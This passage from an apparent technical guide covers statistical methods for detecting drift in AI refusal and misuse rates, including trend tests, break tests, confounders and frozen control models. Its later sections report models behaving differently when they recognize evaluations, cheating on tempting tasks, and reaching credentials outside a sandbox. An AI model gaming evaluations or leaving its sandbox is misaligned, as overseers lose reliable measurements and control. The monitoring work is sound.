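Bai and Perron (1995), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended the idea to several breaks. They assume the rate is constant within each stretch of days and jumps between stretches, and they choose the break dates that minimize the total sum of squared residuals. Trying every combination of dates would be slow, since five breaks in 100 days can be placed in about 75 million ways. But a 90-day series contains only 4,095 unbroken stretches, so a computer can calculate the sum of squares for each stretch once and then find the best combination efficiently.

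There are three kinds of test:

- no breaks against a fixed number k, using the largest F over all sets of k dates;
- no breaks against any number up to a maximum, usually five (the "double maximum" test);
- ℓ breaks against ℓ + 1, which keeps the ℓ dates already found and applies a sup-F test within each stretch.

Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, recommend testing first for any break, then for one more break at a time until a test fails to reject. They use a 1 percent significance level at each step, so that the combined false alarm rate is at most 5 percent for up to five steps.

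They also recommend using a bootstrap to set the thresholds. The analyst multiplies each residual by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, such as +1 or −1, adds back the overall average, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this several hundred times. The resulting thresholds remain valid even if the amount of noise varies from week to week.

The result is the number of breaks, their dates, and an average for each stretch. Each stretch must usually cover at least 15 percent of the series, or about two weeks in a 90-day series.

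### The eight-day series again

The drifting series from the earlier sections has cumulative sums S_t of −1.2, −0.8, −2.2, −3.0, −2.6, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and four of the statistics follow directly from them. The numerator of the slope, Σ(t − t̄)u_t, equals −ΣS_t, which is 10.8. Dividing by Σ(t − t̄)² = 42 gives a slope of 0.26 points a day, while the true drift is 0.4. The CUSUM uses the largest |S_t|, which is 3.0, and Nyblom's statistic uses the sum of squares, 23.4. When the noise variance is known, F_k becomes S_k² × n/(k(n − k)s²), which is largest after day 4.

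The table uses the binomial value s² = 0.95.

| Series | Slope / SE | CUSUM (ordinary residuals) | Nyblom L | Sup-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | −0.95 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| Drift | 1.71 | 1.09 | 0.38 | 4.7 |
| Step | 2.85 | 2.10 | 1.15 | 17.7 |
| Alarm at the 5 percent level | beyond ±1.96 | above 1.358 | above 0.470 | above 8.68 |

All four tests detect the 3-point step, which the three autocorrelation tests missed. None detects the drift at s² = 0.95. All four detect it at s² = 0.50, which the team could get by sending each prompt twice (the statistics become 2.36, 1.50, 0.73 and 9.0). The thresholds for the last three tests are rough for a series this short.

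Software normally estimates s² from the residuals instead, and this can hide a change. In the step series, the residuals around the overall average include the step, so their variance is more than three times the binomial value. With the usual estimates, the CUSUM falls to 1.13 and Nyblom's L to 0.38, and neither raises an alarm. Bai and Perron describe the same problem in their test for an additional break, where leaving that break out of the model makes the variance estimate too large and reduces the test's power. A team using fixed probes can avoid this problem by measuring s² directly.

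### Why they beat autocorrelation tests against slow drift

Suppose the true rate rises in a straight line by a total of D points over n days. The standard error of the estimated rise is about s√(12/n). For 80 percent power in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, D must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

D ≈ 2.80 × s × √(12/n)

The smallest detectable rise therefore shrinks like n^(−1/2).

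For Durbin-Watson, the quantity that matters is the lag-1 autocorrelation r_1, which has a standard error of about 1/√n when there is no drift. A one-sided test needs an expected r_1 of (1.645 + 0.84)/√n, or 2.49/√n. The previous section showed that drift produces r_1 ≈ q/(1 + q), with q = D²/(12s²). When q is small, r_1 is about equal to q, so

D²/(12s²) ≈ 2.49/√n

D ≈ s × √(12 × 2.49) × n^(−1/4)

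The smallest detectable rise now shrinks only like n^(−1/4). The same is true of the Ljung-Box test with a fixed number of lags. Its statistic is roughly n times the sum of the squared autocorrelations, so each autocorrelation must again be some multiple of 1/√n for the test to detect the rise.

Durbin-Watson is less sensitive to small drifts than the trend test because it measures autocorrelation, which multiplies one residual by another, and both contain the drift. If the drift is half as large, the autocorrelation is about a quarter as large. The trend test multiplies each residual by the day's position in the sequence, which the team knows exactly, so half the drift gives half the slope. To halve the smallest detectable rise, the trend test needs four times as many days, and Durbin-Watson needs up to sixteen times.

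For the running example, with n = 90 and s² = 0.95, the approximate calculations are as follows.

1. **Trend test.** 2.80 × 0.975 × √(12/90) = 1.0 points.
2. **Durbin-Watson, one-sided.** The required r_1 is 2.49/√90 = 0.262. Solving q/(1 + q) = 0.262 gives q = 0.355, so D = √(12 × 0.95 × 0.355) = 2.0 points.
3. **Ljung-Box, 10 lags.** For 80 percent power, the drift must add about 16.2 to the statistic (the noncentrality of a chi-squared distribution with 10 degrees of freedom). If all ten autocorrelations were equal to some value ρ, this would require 90 × 10 × ρ² = 16.2, giving ρ = 0.134 and D = 1.3. But the autocorrelation from a straight line falls by about a third by lag 10. Allowing for this, and for the test's own weights, replaces the 10 with about 7.3. Then ρ = 0.157, q = 0.186 and D = 1.5 points.

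The next table adds the dispersion test and the results for 360 days, with the same total rise spread over the longer period.

| Test | Smallest detectable rise, 90 days | Smallest detectable rise, 360 days | Power for a 1-point rise, 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend regression | 1.0 | 0.5 | 81% |
| Ljung-Box, 10 lags | 1.5 | 0.9 | 23% |
| Durbin-Watson, one-sided | 2.0 | 1.3 | 18% |
| Dispersion test | 2.2 | 1.5 | 15% |

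So if refusals rise from 5 to 6 percent over a quarter, the trend test will probably detect it and the others probably won't. These figures are approximations from formulas for long series. They assume independent noise and ignore the extra variability that drift adds to the autocorrelations. The detectable rises are proportional to s, so with the measured s² of 0.50 each would be about 25 percent smaller.

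If the drift continues at a constant rate, the total rise grows with the series length n, so every test improves faster as n increases. The smallest detectable slope shrinks like n^(−3/2) for the trend test and n^(−5/4) for Durbin-Watson.

The other tests in this section share most of the trend test's advantage, because drift enters S_t directly, not squared. Rougher calculations of the same kind put the smallest detectable rise over 90 days at a little over 1.0 points for Nyblom, and between 1.1 and 1.2 for the CUSUM and sup-F. This fits *Optimally Testing General Breaking Processes in Linear Time Series Models*, in which Elliott and Müller (2004) proved that, for a large class of lasting changes, tests designed for different members of the class have the same power in long series. The class includes frequent small breaks, rare large ones and smooth transitions, but not a single break. In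 their calculations, the differences in power were small for a single break too, and simulations with 100 observations gave similar results.

### When the change has the wrong shape for the test

A break test fits flat stretches to the data, so it represents a gradual change as one or more sudden steps. Suppose refusals rise steadily by 2 points over 90 days. The best single split is in the middle, where it removes three quarters of the variation caused by the rise. This contributes about nD²/(16s²) = 24 to the F statistic, well above the threshold of 8.68, so the sup-F test would usually report a step of about 1 point around day 45. The exact date is mostly due to chance, because a split at day 30 or day 60 removes 89 percent as much variation, and a little noise can move the best split a long way.

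The Bai-Perron procedure would next test each half for another break. Each half contains half of the rise over half of the days, so the rise contributes only an eighth as much to F, about 3, and the procedure would probably stop at one false step. With a 4-point rise, the contribution is 95 for the first split and 12 for each half, so the procedure could report three false steps of about 1 point each. A longer series makes F larger and allows the procedure to find more false steps.

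Boldea and Hall state that their methods are for parameters that change abruptly, and Elliott and Müller warn that an alarm from a test for a single break does not imply that there was a single break. A team that gets a break date can also fit a straight line and check whether the line or the break leaves the smaller sum of squared residuals. For the 2-point ramp, the line's sum should be smaller by about eight times the noise variance, which is a useful difference. For a 1-point ramp, the difference is only about twice the noise variance, too little to decide between them.

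The trend test has the opposite problem, because it fits a slope even when the average changed in a single step. It still detects a step in the middle of the period quite well. Over 90 days, the step must be about 0.66 points, compared with 0.58 for a test that is given the date. But the fitted slope overstates the change, so a 1-point step halfway through gives an estimated rise of about 1.5 points.

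Changes that reverse are more serious, because the trend test can miss them completely. Suppose a provider gradually tightens a safety filter and then loosens it again, so that refusals rise by 2 points over 45 days and fall back over the next 45. S_t is negative in the first half and positive in the second, so the two halves cancel in ΣS_t. The expected slope is zero, and the test raises an alarm about as often as it would for a constant rate. The Nyblom test squares the cumulative sums, so they can't cancel, but its smallest detectable rise still increases from about 1.0 to about 1.6 points. Ljung-Box and Durbin-Watson lose very little sensitivity, because refusal rates on neighboring days are still similar. Bai-Perron with two breaks would fit a low level, a high level and another low level, which is crude but more accurate than a constant rate.

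### Choosing a test

| What the team wants to know | Test | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Has the rate risen or fallen over the period? | Regression on time | A slope with a margin of error |
| Did it change on a date known in advance? | Ordinary F-test | The difference between two averages |
| Did it jump once, and when? | Sup-F | A date and two averages |
| Did it jump several times? | Bai-Perron | A number of breaks, with dates and averages |
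| Has the average moved in some lasting way? | Nyblom or CUSUM | An alarm, and for the CUSUM a plot |
| Is there any pattern from day to day? | Ljung-Box | An alarm |

When a test requires the date of a suspected change in advance, that date must come from outside the data, such as from a provider's changelog. Boldea and Hall caution that even then, a significant result may reflect a change on another date.

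Elliott and Müller's results suggest that Nyblom or a similar test loses little power when the form of a lasting change is unknown, so not knowing the form is a weak reason to use a general residual test like Ljung-Box instead. A better reason is that the change may not last. In a weekly cycle, or a disturbance that comes and goes every few days, the positive and negative residuals cancel before S_t gets far from zero. The tests for a changing average therefore have little power against such patterns, but Ljung-Box can detect them easily.

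The Ljung-Box test is also useful on the residuals from the trend regression. If those residuals are still autocorrelated, the noise is probably not independent, and the standard error of the slope is wrong. The autocorrelation could also come from a change that a straight line doesn't describe, such as a rise followed by a fall.

Running every test in the table and reporting whichever gives an alarm would push the false alarm rate far above 5 percent. A sensible compromise is to choose two tests in advance, the trend regression and Ljung-Box on its residuals, and run each at the 2.5 percent level. The combined false alarm rate is then at most about 5 percent if the noise is independent. The smallest rise the trend test can detect over 90 days increases only from 1.0 to about 1.1 points.

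## Confounders that persist from day to day, and comparisons that remove them

The thresholds for the trend test and its relatives hold only if each day's noise is independent of the previous day's noise. Sampling noise meets this condition, but confounders usually don't. If a news story brings in more requests that the model tends to refuse, many such requests will still arrive the next day. Similarly, a revised grader stays in place until someone revises it again. This persistence can make a trend test raise an alarm when the model has not changed.

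### How persistence imitates a trend

The simplest description of such a confounder is a first-order autoregression:

c_t = φ c_{t−1} + v_t

Here v_t is an independent disturbance each day, and φ (phi), between 0 and 1, is the fraction of yesterday's deviation that carries over. With φ = 0.8, an event that adds 1 point to the refusal rate on Monday still adds 0.8 points on Tuesday, 0.64 on Wednesday and about 0.1 ten days after the event.

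Deviations that last are slow to average out. The variance of an average over n days is approximately

(σ²/n) × (1 + 2ρ_1 + 2ρ_2 + …)

where σ² is the ordinary variance and ρ_k is the autocorrelation at lag k. The long-run variance is σ² times the bracket. For a first-order autoregression ρ_k is φ^k, and the bracket adds up to (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). A fitted slope is also a weighted sum of the daily rates, so its variance grows by about the same factor.

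Suppose for now that the confounder accounts for all the day-to-day variation. The team fits a line to 90 days of data, estimates the noise from the residuals, and raises an alarm when the slope is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

| φ | Long-run variance ÷ ordinary variance | Equivalent number of independent days | False alarms at a nominal 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90 | 5% |
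| 0.5 | 3 | 30 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 10 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 5 | 65% |

At φ = 0.8, the true standard error of the slope is three times what the software prints. Ninety days then contain about as much information as ten independent days, and the confounder can easily be low in the early weeks and high in the late weeks by chance.

Sampling noise makes the persistence harder to detect. If the sampling noise has its usual variance of 0.95 and a confounder has φ = 0.9 and a variance of 0.2, the confounder's typical size is 0.45 points, less than half that of the sampling noise. The lag-1 autocorrelation of the measured rate is then 0.2 × 0.9/1.15 = 0.16, which is within the ±0.21 range for white noise over 90 days. The trend test would still raise a false alarm more than a quarter of the time. A Ljung-Box test on the residuals from the trend line would usually miss this confounder too, because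 fitting the line removes part of it.

Collecting more responses per day makes the problem worse. Going from 500 to 5,000 a day shrinks the sampling noise but not the confounder, so the confounder makes up more of the variation and the false alarm rate rises above 50 percent.

### Random walks

At φ = 1 the confounder is a random walk, which has no average to return to. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 periods long, and regressed one on the other. The usual t-test at the 5 percent level was significant in 76 of the 100 pairs. The t-statistic averaged 4.5 in absolute value, compared with the roughly 0.8 expected if the test were valid, and they calculated that a true 5 percent test would need a threshold of 11.2 instead of about 2. When they used series made of a random walk plus independent white noise,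 which resembles a refusal rate with a wandering confounder and sampling noise, the test was significant in 64 percent of pairs.

A team looking for the cause of a rise in the refusal rate could easily make this mistake. If it plots that rate against the number of active users, and both have wandered over the quarter, the correlation may look convincing even if the two are unrelated.

A random walk can also seem to follow time itself. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, regressed random walks with no trend on time and got R² values around 0.44, whatever the length of the series. For a 90-day series, the trend test's false alarm rate is about 87 percent by a rough calculation.

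Waiting for more data doesn't help, because the t-statistic for unrelated random walks grows without limit as the series gets longer, as Phillips (1985) proved in *Understanding Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*. The Durbin-Watson statistic goes to zero, so a low value can warn of a spurious relationship. Durlauf and Phillips (1986), in *Trends Versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, found the statistic valuable for the same purpose when the analyst has fitted a time trend. The warning is weaker for behavior rates, because sampling noise pushes the statistic back toward 2.

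A refusal rate can't follow a random walk forever, since it has to stay between 0 and 100 percent, but it might resemble one over a few months. If the rate wanders because the model itself keeps changing, as when the provider repeatedly retrains a router, the alarm correctly signals a change in behavior, and the straight line is misleading only as a forecast.

### Two rises with an unchanged model

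Some confounders simply move in one direction. Suppose a model refuses 20 percent of requests about one sensitive topic and 1 percent of all other requests. If the topic's share of traffic is w, the refusal rate is

0.20w + 0.01(1 − w)

When w grows from 10.5 to 15.8 percent, the refusal rate rises from 3 to 4 percent, although the model treats every request exactly as before. If this happens steadily over 90 days, a trend test on 500 sampled requests a day will detect the rise about nine times in ten. The production refusal rate did rise, so this isn't a false alarm in the statistical sense.

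A grader can produce the same effect. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it catches, and its specificity is the share of clean responses that it labels as clean. If the true rate of tool misuse is θ, then

measured rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Suppose the true misuse rate θ is 1 percent and the grader has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. The measured rate is then 0.90 + 0.99 = 1.89 percent, so more than half of the flagged responses are clean. If an update to the grader lowers its specificity to 98.5 percent, the measured rate rises to 2.39 percent. With the original grader, the true misuse rate would have to rise from 1 to about 1.56 percent to produce the same increase. Sensitivity matters much less because only 1 response in 100 is misuse, so a fall in sensitivity from 90 to 80 percent would lower the measured rate by only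 0.1 points.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both quantities from examples that people and the grader have each labeled, and uses them to correct the measured rate. Solving the equation above for θ gives such a correction:

θ = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The specificity is hard to estimate precisely enough. With 500 hand-labeled clean responses, the standard error of the estimate is 0.44 percentage points, almost as large as the slip in the example.

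Graders change in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) revised its monitor for cheating in evaluations several times to reduce false positives, and checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. This was sensible, but a daily cheating rate measured across the revisions would probably have fallen even if the models had not changed.

### Econometric repairs and what they cost

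The Newey-West method, from 1987, keeps the fitted line and corrects its standard error. In place of the ordinary variance of the residuals, it uses an estimate of the long-run variance:

γ_0 + 2 Σ_{k=1..L} (1 − k/(L + 1)) γ_k

Here γ_k is the sample autocovariance at lag k, roughly the average product of residuals k days apart, and L is the number of lags. (For a slope, software first multiplies each residual by the day's distance from the middle of the period, which has a similar effect.)

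A common rule of thumb gives about four lags for 90 days, which is too few for a persistent confounder. With φ = 0.8, the formula recovers a variance ratio of 3.6 instead of 9, and the trend test still raises false alarms about 21 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent for φ = 0.5. Both false alarm rates assume that the team knows the autocovariances exactly, but estimates of them from short series tend to be too low. *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (Wu, You and Zou, 2016) reports simulations that tested for a relationship between unrelated series with φ = 0.9 and 100 observations. Even with a time trend in the regression, the ordinary test found a relationship in more than 40 percent of cases, and the Newey-West version did so in more than 30 percent.

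Adding lags captures more of the persistence, but it can also hide real drift. A straight-line rise of D points adds nearly D²/12 to the autocovariance at every short lag, as an earlier section showed. If the analyst has subtracted only an average, the Newey-West formula includes this amount about L + 1 times. Casini, Deng and Perron (2021), in *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification*, proved more generally that unmodeled changes in the mean raise every sample autocovariance by the same positive amount. The estimated long-run variance is therefore too large, and tests that divide by it lose power.

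The next table shows how much this affects the CUSUM test, which raises an alarm above 1.358. It gives the value that a steady rise over 90 days would produce by itself, with s² = 0.95 and no confounder.

| Total rise | Known s² | Newey-West, 4 lags | Newey-West, 12 lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.22 | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| 2 points | 2.43 | 1.49 | 1.10 |
| 4 points | 4.87 | 1.76 | 1.19 |

With 12 lags, the statistic never exceeds about 1.23, however large the rise, because the variance estimate grows along with the drift. A test can even become less likely to raise an alarm as the change gets larger. Casini and colleagues list Vogelsang (1999) and Deng and Perron (2006) among the simulation studies that found such power problems. This drop in power can happen when software sets the number of lags from the data, because a larger drift makes the series look more persistent, which leads the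 software to use more lags. In the table, going from a 2-point rise with 4 lags to a 4-point rise with 12 lags lowers the statistic from 1.49 to 1.19.

The trend regression avoids this problem when the drift is linear, because it removes the trend before estimating the variance. Drift that rises and then falls would still inflate the estimate. Casini and colleagues recommend calculating autocovariances within short stretches of the series, using each stretch's own average, and then combining them. This should work well if the confounder fades much faster than the model drifts, but less well if they change at similar speeds.

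Analysts can also model the autocorrelation first, which econometricians call prewhitening. They estimate φ and work with y_t − φy_{t−1}, which turns a first-order autoregression back into white noise. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, a regression with a time trend and prewhitening had a false alarm rate of about 6.6 percent, compared with over 30 percent for Newey-West.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how far to trust this correction. *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, by McCallum, argues that a conscientious researcher would notice the autocorrelated residuals and re-estimate with a correction. In McCallum's simulations, this brought rejection rates very close to the correct ones. Nelson and Kang found that a correction of this type only partly removed the bias toward finding trends in random walks. This may be because a fitted time trend absorbs some of the wandering,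 so the estimate of φ is too low.

Prewhitening also changes what drift looks like. If the true rate shifts by d and stays there, the first residual after the shift contains all of d, but every later one contains only d − φd = d(1 − φ). With φ = 0.8, a 3-point step becomes one residual of 3 points followed by residuals of 0.6 points. A team that inspects the residuals could mistake the lasting shift for one bad day.

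If φ is correct, the confounder causes this loss, not prewhitening. When φ is 0.8, prewhitening also reduces the confounder's standard deviation to 0.6 of its original size, so the ratio of the lasting shift to the noise falls to a third of its original value. Dividing by the correct long-run standard deviation instead would reduce the ratio by the same factor of three.

The more serious risk is that the team mistakes drift for persistence. A steady rise of 3 points over 90 days produces a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.44 even without a confounder. If the team treats this as φ, it removes 44 percent of the drift and slightly increases the noise, which cuts the ratio of drift to noise by about half. Fitting a straight line and φ together avoids this problem when the drift is linear, but not when it has another shape.

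Differencing goes further and sets φ to 1, so the analyst works with the daily changes y_t − y_{t−1}. Granger and Newbold recommended it for highly autocorrelated series. It reduced the share of false relationships between random walks from 76 to 8 percent. They cited a regression of British consumption on money stock and autonomous expenditure in which the adjusted R² was 0.99 for levels and −0.03 for changes. But they wrote that differencing was no "universal sure-fire solution". It suits behavior rates badly: a rise of 1 point over 90 days averages 0.011 points a day, while the sampling noise in each daily change has a standard deviation of 1.38 points.

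Averaging the daily changes doesn't recover the trend. As Nau points out in *Notes on the random walk model*, the average change is just the last value minus the first, divided by n − 1. The values from the 88 days in between cancel out. The estimated total rise therefore has a standard error of 1.38 points, compared with 0.36 for the trend regression, and the smallest detectable rise is 3.9 points instead of 1.0. Software that treats the daily changes as independent would report a standard error of 13 points.

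Comparing each day with a moving average of recent days has a similar drawback. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* that moving baselines let changes pass without an alarm if they are slow enough.

### The identification limit

Suppose one of these repairs works perfectly, and the team knows that its measured rate has risen by more than sampling noise and ordinary persistence can explain. The team still can't tell whether m_t or c_t changed, because it has only learned about their sum. Econometricians call terms unidentified when more data of the same kind can't separate them.

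The team could use an assumption in place of data, for example that confounders always fade within two weeks, so any longer change must come from the model. The sensitive topic that kept growing for 90 days and the permanent slip in the grader would both violate this assumption.

The two terms may also affect each other. Xie notes that users adapt to earlier responses. If a model becomes stricter about a topic and users stop asking about it, the production refusal rate could return to normal while the model stays strict.

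To separate the terms, the team needs a second measurement in which m_t and c_t enter differently. Four are practical:

- **Reweighting** calculates the rate for each topic and combines the rates using a fixed topic mix.
- **Regrading** applies today's grader to stored answers from an earlier period.
- **Fixed probes** hold the requests constant.
- **A control series** applies the same prompts and the same grader to a frozen model.

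The table shows the change, in points, that each would ideally show in three situations.

| What happened | Raw production rate | Reweighted rate | Old answers, regraded | Fixed probes | Live model minus control, on the probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensitive topic grew | +1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The grader's specificity slipped | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| The model became 1 point stricter on every topic | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

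No two rows are the same, so you can identify the cause from the combination of results, but not from the raw rate. Real measurements will be less clear, because each design has its own weaknesses.

### Reweighting and regrading

In the topic example, the team would keep the weights at 10.5 and 89.5 percent. On day 90 the reweighted refusal rate is 0.105 × 20 + 0.895 × 1 = 3.0 percent, the same as on day 1.

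Reweighting corrects only for shifts between the topics that the team has defined. If "medicines" is one topic and users move from asking about side effects to asking about overdoses, refusals will rise within that topic, and reweighting won't remove the rise. Narrower topics reduce this problem but leave fewer responses in each. The program that sorts requests into topics can also change, just as a grader can.

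Reweighting adds noise when a topic becomes rare. If the sensitive topic shrank to 2 percent of traffic, about 10 of the day's 500 responses would receive 10.5 percent of the weight. The standard error of the reweighted rate would roughly double, from 0.7 to 1.4 points. A topic that didn't exist in the reference period has no weight, so the team has to choose one or leave the topic out.

Regrading stored answers costs little and directly measures changes in the grader. Suppose the team has stored 5,000 answers from the first weeks. If the grader's specificity has since fallen from 99 to 98.5 percent, it will flag about 25 more of them today than it did originally. Because the answers are the same, their sampling noise cancels and only changed labels affect the difference. If the grader also changes some labels at random, say 50 in each direction, the standard error of the difference is about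 11, so 25 extra flags are still a little over two standard errors from zero.

The team should regrade the old answers with the new grader instead of preserving the old grader, which may become unavailable if a provider retires the model it runs on. Regrading requires storing everything the grader needs, which for tool misuse includes the tools' outputs as well as the model's replies.

Regrading assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes on old and new answers. If an update makes the model's refusals longer and more polite, the grader might miss more of the new refusals than of the old ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one calibration of a grader for several models without justification. It adds that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can reverse the apparent direction of the difference. Most comparisons in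 drift monitoring are near ties, so a team that finds a change of half a point should have people label some new answers too.

### Fixed probes and models that recognize them

Fixed probes completely remove the effect of changes in the request mix, but they gradually stop representing what users do. A set written in January doesn't cover a feature added to the product in March. The team can replace the set from time to time, running the old and new probes side by side for a few weeks to join the two series. The overlap doubles the amount of probing during those weeks, and joining the series adds some error.

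Models may also recognize the probes as tests, which is a newer difficulty. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, write that models often remark that an interaction is an evaluation and speculate about what it is testing. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety evaluations and in comparable production situations. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct.

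A team that monitors drift can tolerate a constant gap between probes and production, because it affects the level of the series and not its trend. A gap that changes when the model changes is much worse. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that suggests how large the effect could be. The experiment gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with or without an added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent, but that of Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 percent. A team whose probes contained such a line would have measured a fall of 46 points between the two versions, compared with 23 points without it. The post describes its results as very tentative, and the comparison uses one environment and an unusually blunt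 hint.

This is hard to correct for because the gap can go in either direction. OpenAI's models looked worse under evaluation than in use, while Fable 5.2 behaved better when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. Providers have published little about the size of the effect. Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the system card for offering little or no estimate of how much the behavior changed.

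Probes made from real user requests should be harder to recognize as tests than invented ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment and monitoring of real use alongside static evaluations. A team outside the company has fewer real requests to draw on, but it can replay its own users' requests with their consent.

### A frozen control model

For the control series, the team sends the probes to an unchanging reference model on the same day and grades the answers with the same grader. If the control's measured rate is x_t, with its own baseline μ′ and sampling noise e′_t, then

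y_t − x_t = (μ − μ′) + m_t + (e_t − e′_t)

The shared confounder cancels in the difference between the two models, so the team can run a trend test on that difference. Its sampling variance is the sum of the two models' variances. If both models refuse about 5 percent of the time, the variance roughly doubles, from 0.95 to 1.9.

Whether the control is worthwhile depends on the confounder. For the small but persistent one described earlier, with φ = 0.9 and a variance of 0.2, the smallest rise that a trend test on the live series alone can detect with 80 percent power is about 1.9 points, even if the team knows the long-run variance exactly. Using the control lowers this to about 1.4 points. Sending each probe to the control four times cuts the control's contribution to the noise by three quarters and lowers the smallest detectable rise to about 1.1 points. If the same confounder had φ = 0.5,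 a control that answered each probe once would add more noise than it removed. It would still protect against a permanent change in the grader, which no correction to the standard error can do.

Subtracting the control's rate removes a confounder completely only if the confounder affects both models equally. If the grader's slip adds 0.5 points to the live model's rate but only 0.3 to the control's, because the control writes in a plainer style, the remaining 0.2 points look like drift. The problem is larger when the team sends production requests to both models. In the topic example, suppose the live model refuses 20 percent of requests about the sensitive topic and the control refuses 10 percent. The topic's growth then raises the live rate by 1 point and the control's by about half a point, so about half of the false rise remains. The team could estimate a scaling factor by regressing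 one series on the other, but if both series wander, the regression can show a relationship that doesn't exist, which is Granger and Newbold's problem. Reweighting both series to a fixed topic mix before subtracting is safer.

Keeping a model frozen can also be difficult, because a provider can retire an old version or change how it serves that version without changing the name. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the team can keep the same files, software and hardware for as long as it likes. Open-weight models may also recognize tests. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. This matters less for a control than for the live model, since a frozen model should respond to the same probe in the same way, on average, every day. But the control can't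 cancel the effect of an update that makes the live model better at recognizing the probes.

A model on the team's own machines also doesn't share the provider's hardware or busy hours, so comparing against it can't remove their effects. An older version from the same provider might share them, but the team can't verify that it is frozen. Running both controls costs more, but if the two controls' rates diverge, the provider has probably changed the older version or how it serves that version.

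## How many responses, how many days, and how many false alarms

By the earlier formula, the smallest total rise that the trend test can detect over T days is

D = s × √(94/T)

at 80 percent power and a two-sided 5 percent significance level, if the noise is independent. Here s is the standard deviation of one day's sampling noise. At a refusal rate of 5 percent, the smallest detectable rises, in percentage points, are as follows.

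| Responses a day | s | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.18 | 3.86 | 2.23 | 1.58 | 1.11 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Only the total number of responses matters here. Detecting a 1-point rise takes about 45,000 responses, whether the team collects 500 a day for 90 days or 1,500 a day for 30. Behaviors that occur in about 50 percent of responses are noisier, so 500 responses a day for 90 days would reveal only rises of 2.3 points or more. The table understates how well fixed probes detect a rise, because their s is usually below the binomial value.

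### The floor that a confounder sets

A confounder that persists from day to day adds its own long-run variance to the sampling variance:

D = √(s² + σ_c² × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)) × √(94/T)

Here σ_c is the confounder's standard deviation and φ is its lag-1 autocorrelation. The next table uses σ_c = 0.5 points and φ = 0.7, and assumes the team knows the long-run variance.

| Responses a day | No confounder, 90 days | Confounder, 90 days | Confounder, 365 days |
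|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Collecting ten times as many responses reduces the smallest detectable rise from 1.6 to 1.3 points, but no number of responses reduces it below 1.2 in 90 days. Above about 335 responses a day, the confounder contributes more uncertainty than sampling.

A team that can collect 5,000 responses a day would do better to take 2,500 from the live model and 2,500 from a frozen control. If the confounder affects both models equally, it cancels out in the comparison, and the smallest detectable rise falls to about 0.6 points.

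### Rare behaviors

To compare two periods, or two models, with n independent responses each, the team needs

n = 7.85 × (p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2)) / (p_2 − p_1)²

where p_1 and p_2 are the two rates and 7.85 is 2.80². The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes a calculation of this kind.

Suppose tool misuse doubles from 1 to 2 per 10,000 sessions. The formula gives about 235,000 sessions per period, with about 24 cases expected in the first and 47 in the second. At 500 sessions a day, each period would last 470 days. If the doubling is gradual, the trend test needs about 1.4 million sessions in total.

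These figures assume a perfect grader. If the grader wrongly flags 1 clean session in 1,000, a rise in the true rate from 1 to 2 per 10,000 shows up as a rise from about 11 to 12, and the number of sessions needed per period increases to about 1.8 million. For behaviors this rare, a person or a second, stricter grader has to check the flagged sessions.

Detecting small differences between moderately rare rates also takes many responses. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that the model is supposed to stay inside. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, versus 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. A few dozen scenarios per model would be enough to establish the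 improvement over Mythos 5, but telling 3.1 from 3.3 percent would take about 120,000 per model. With 1,000 scenarios each, the difference of 0.2 percentage points would have a standard error of 0.8 points.

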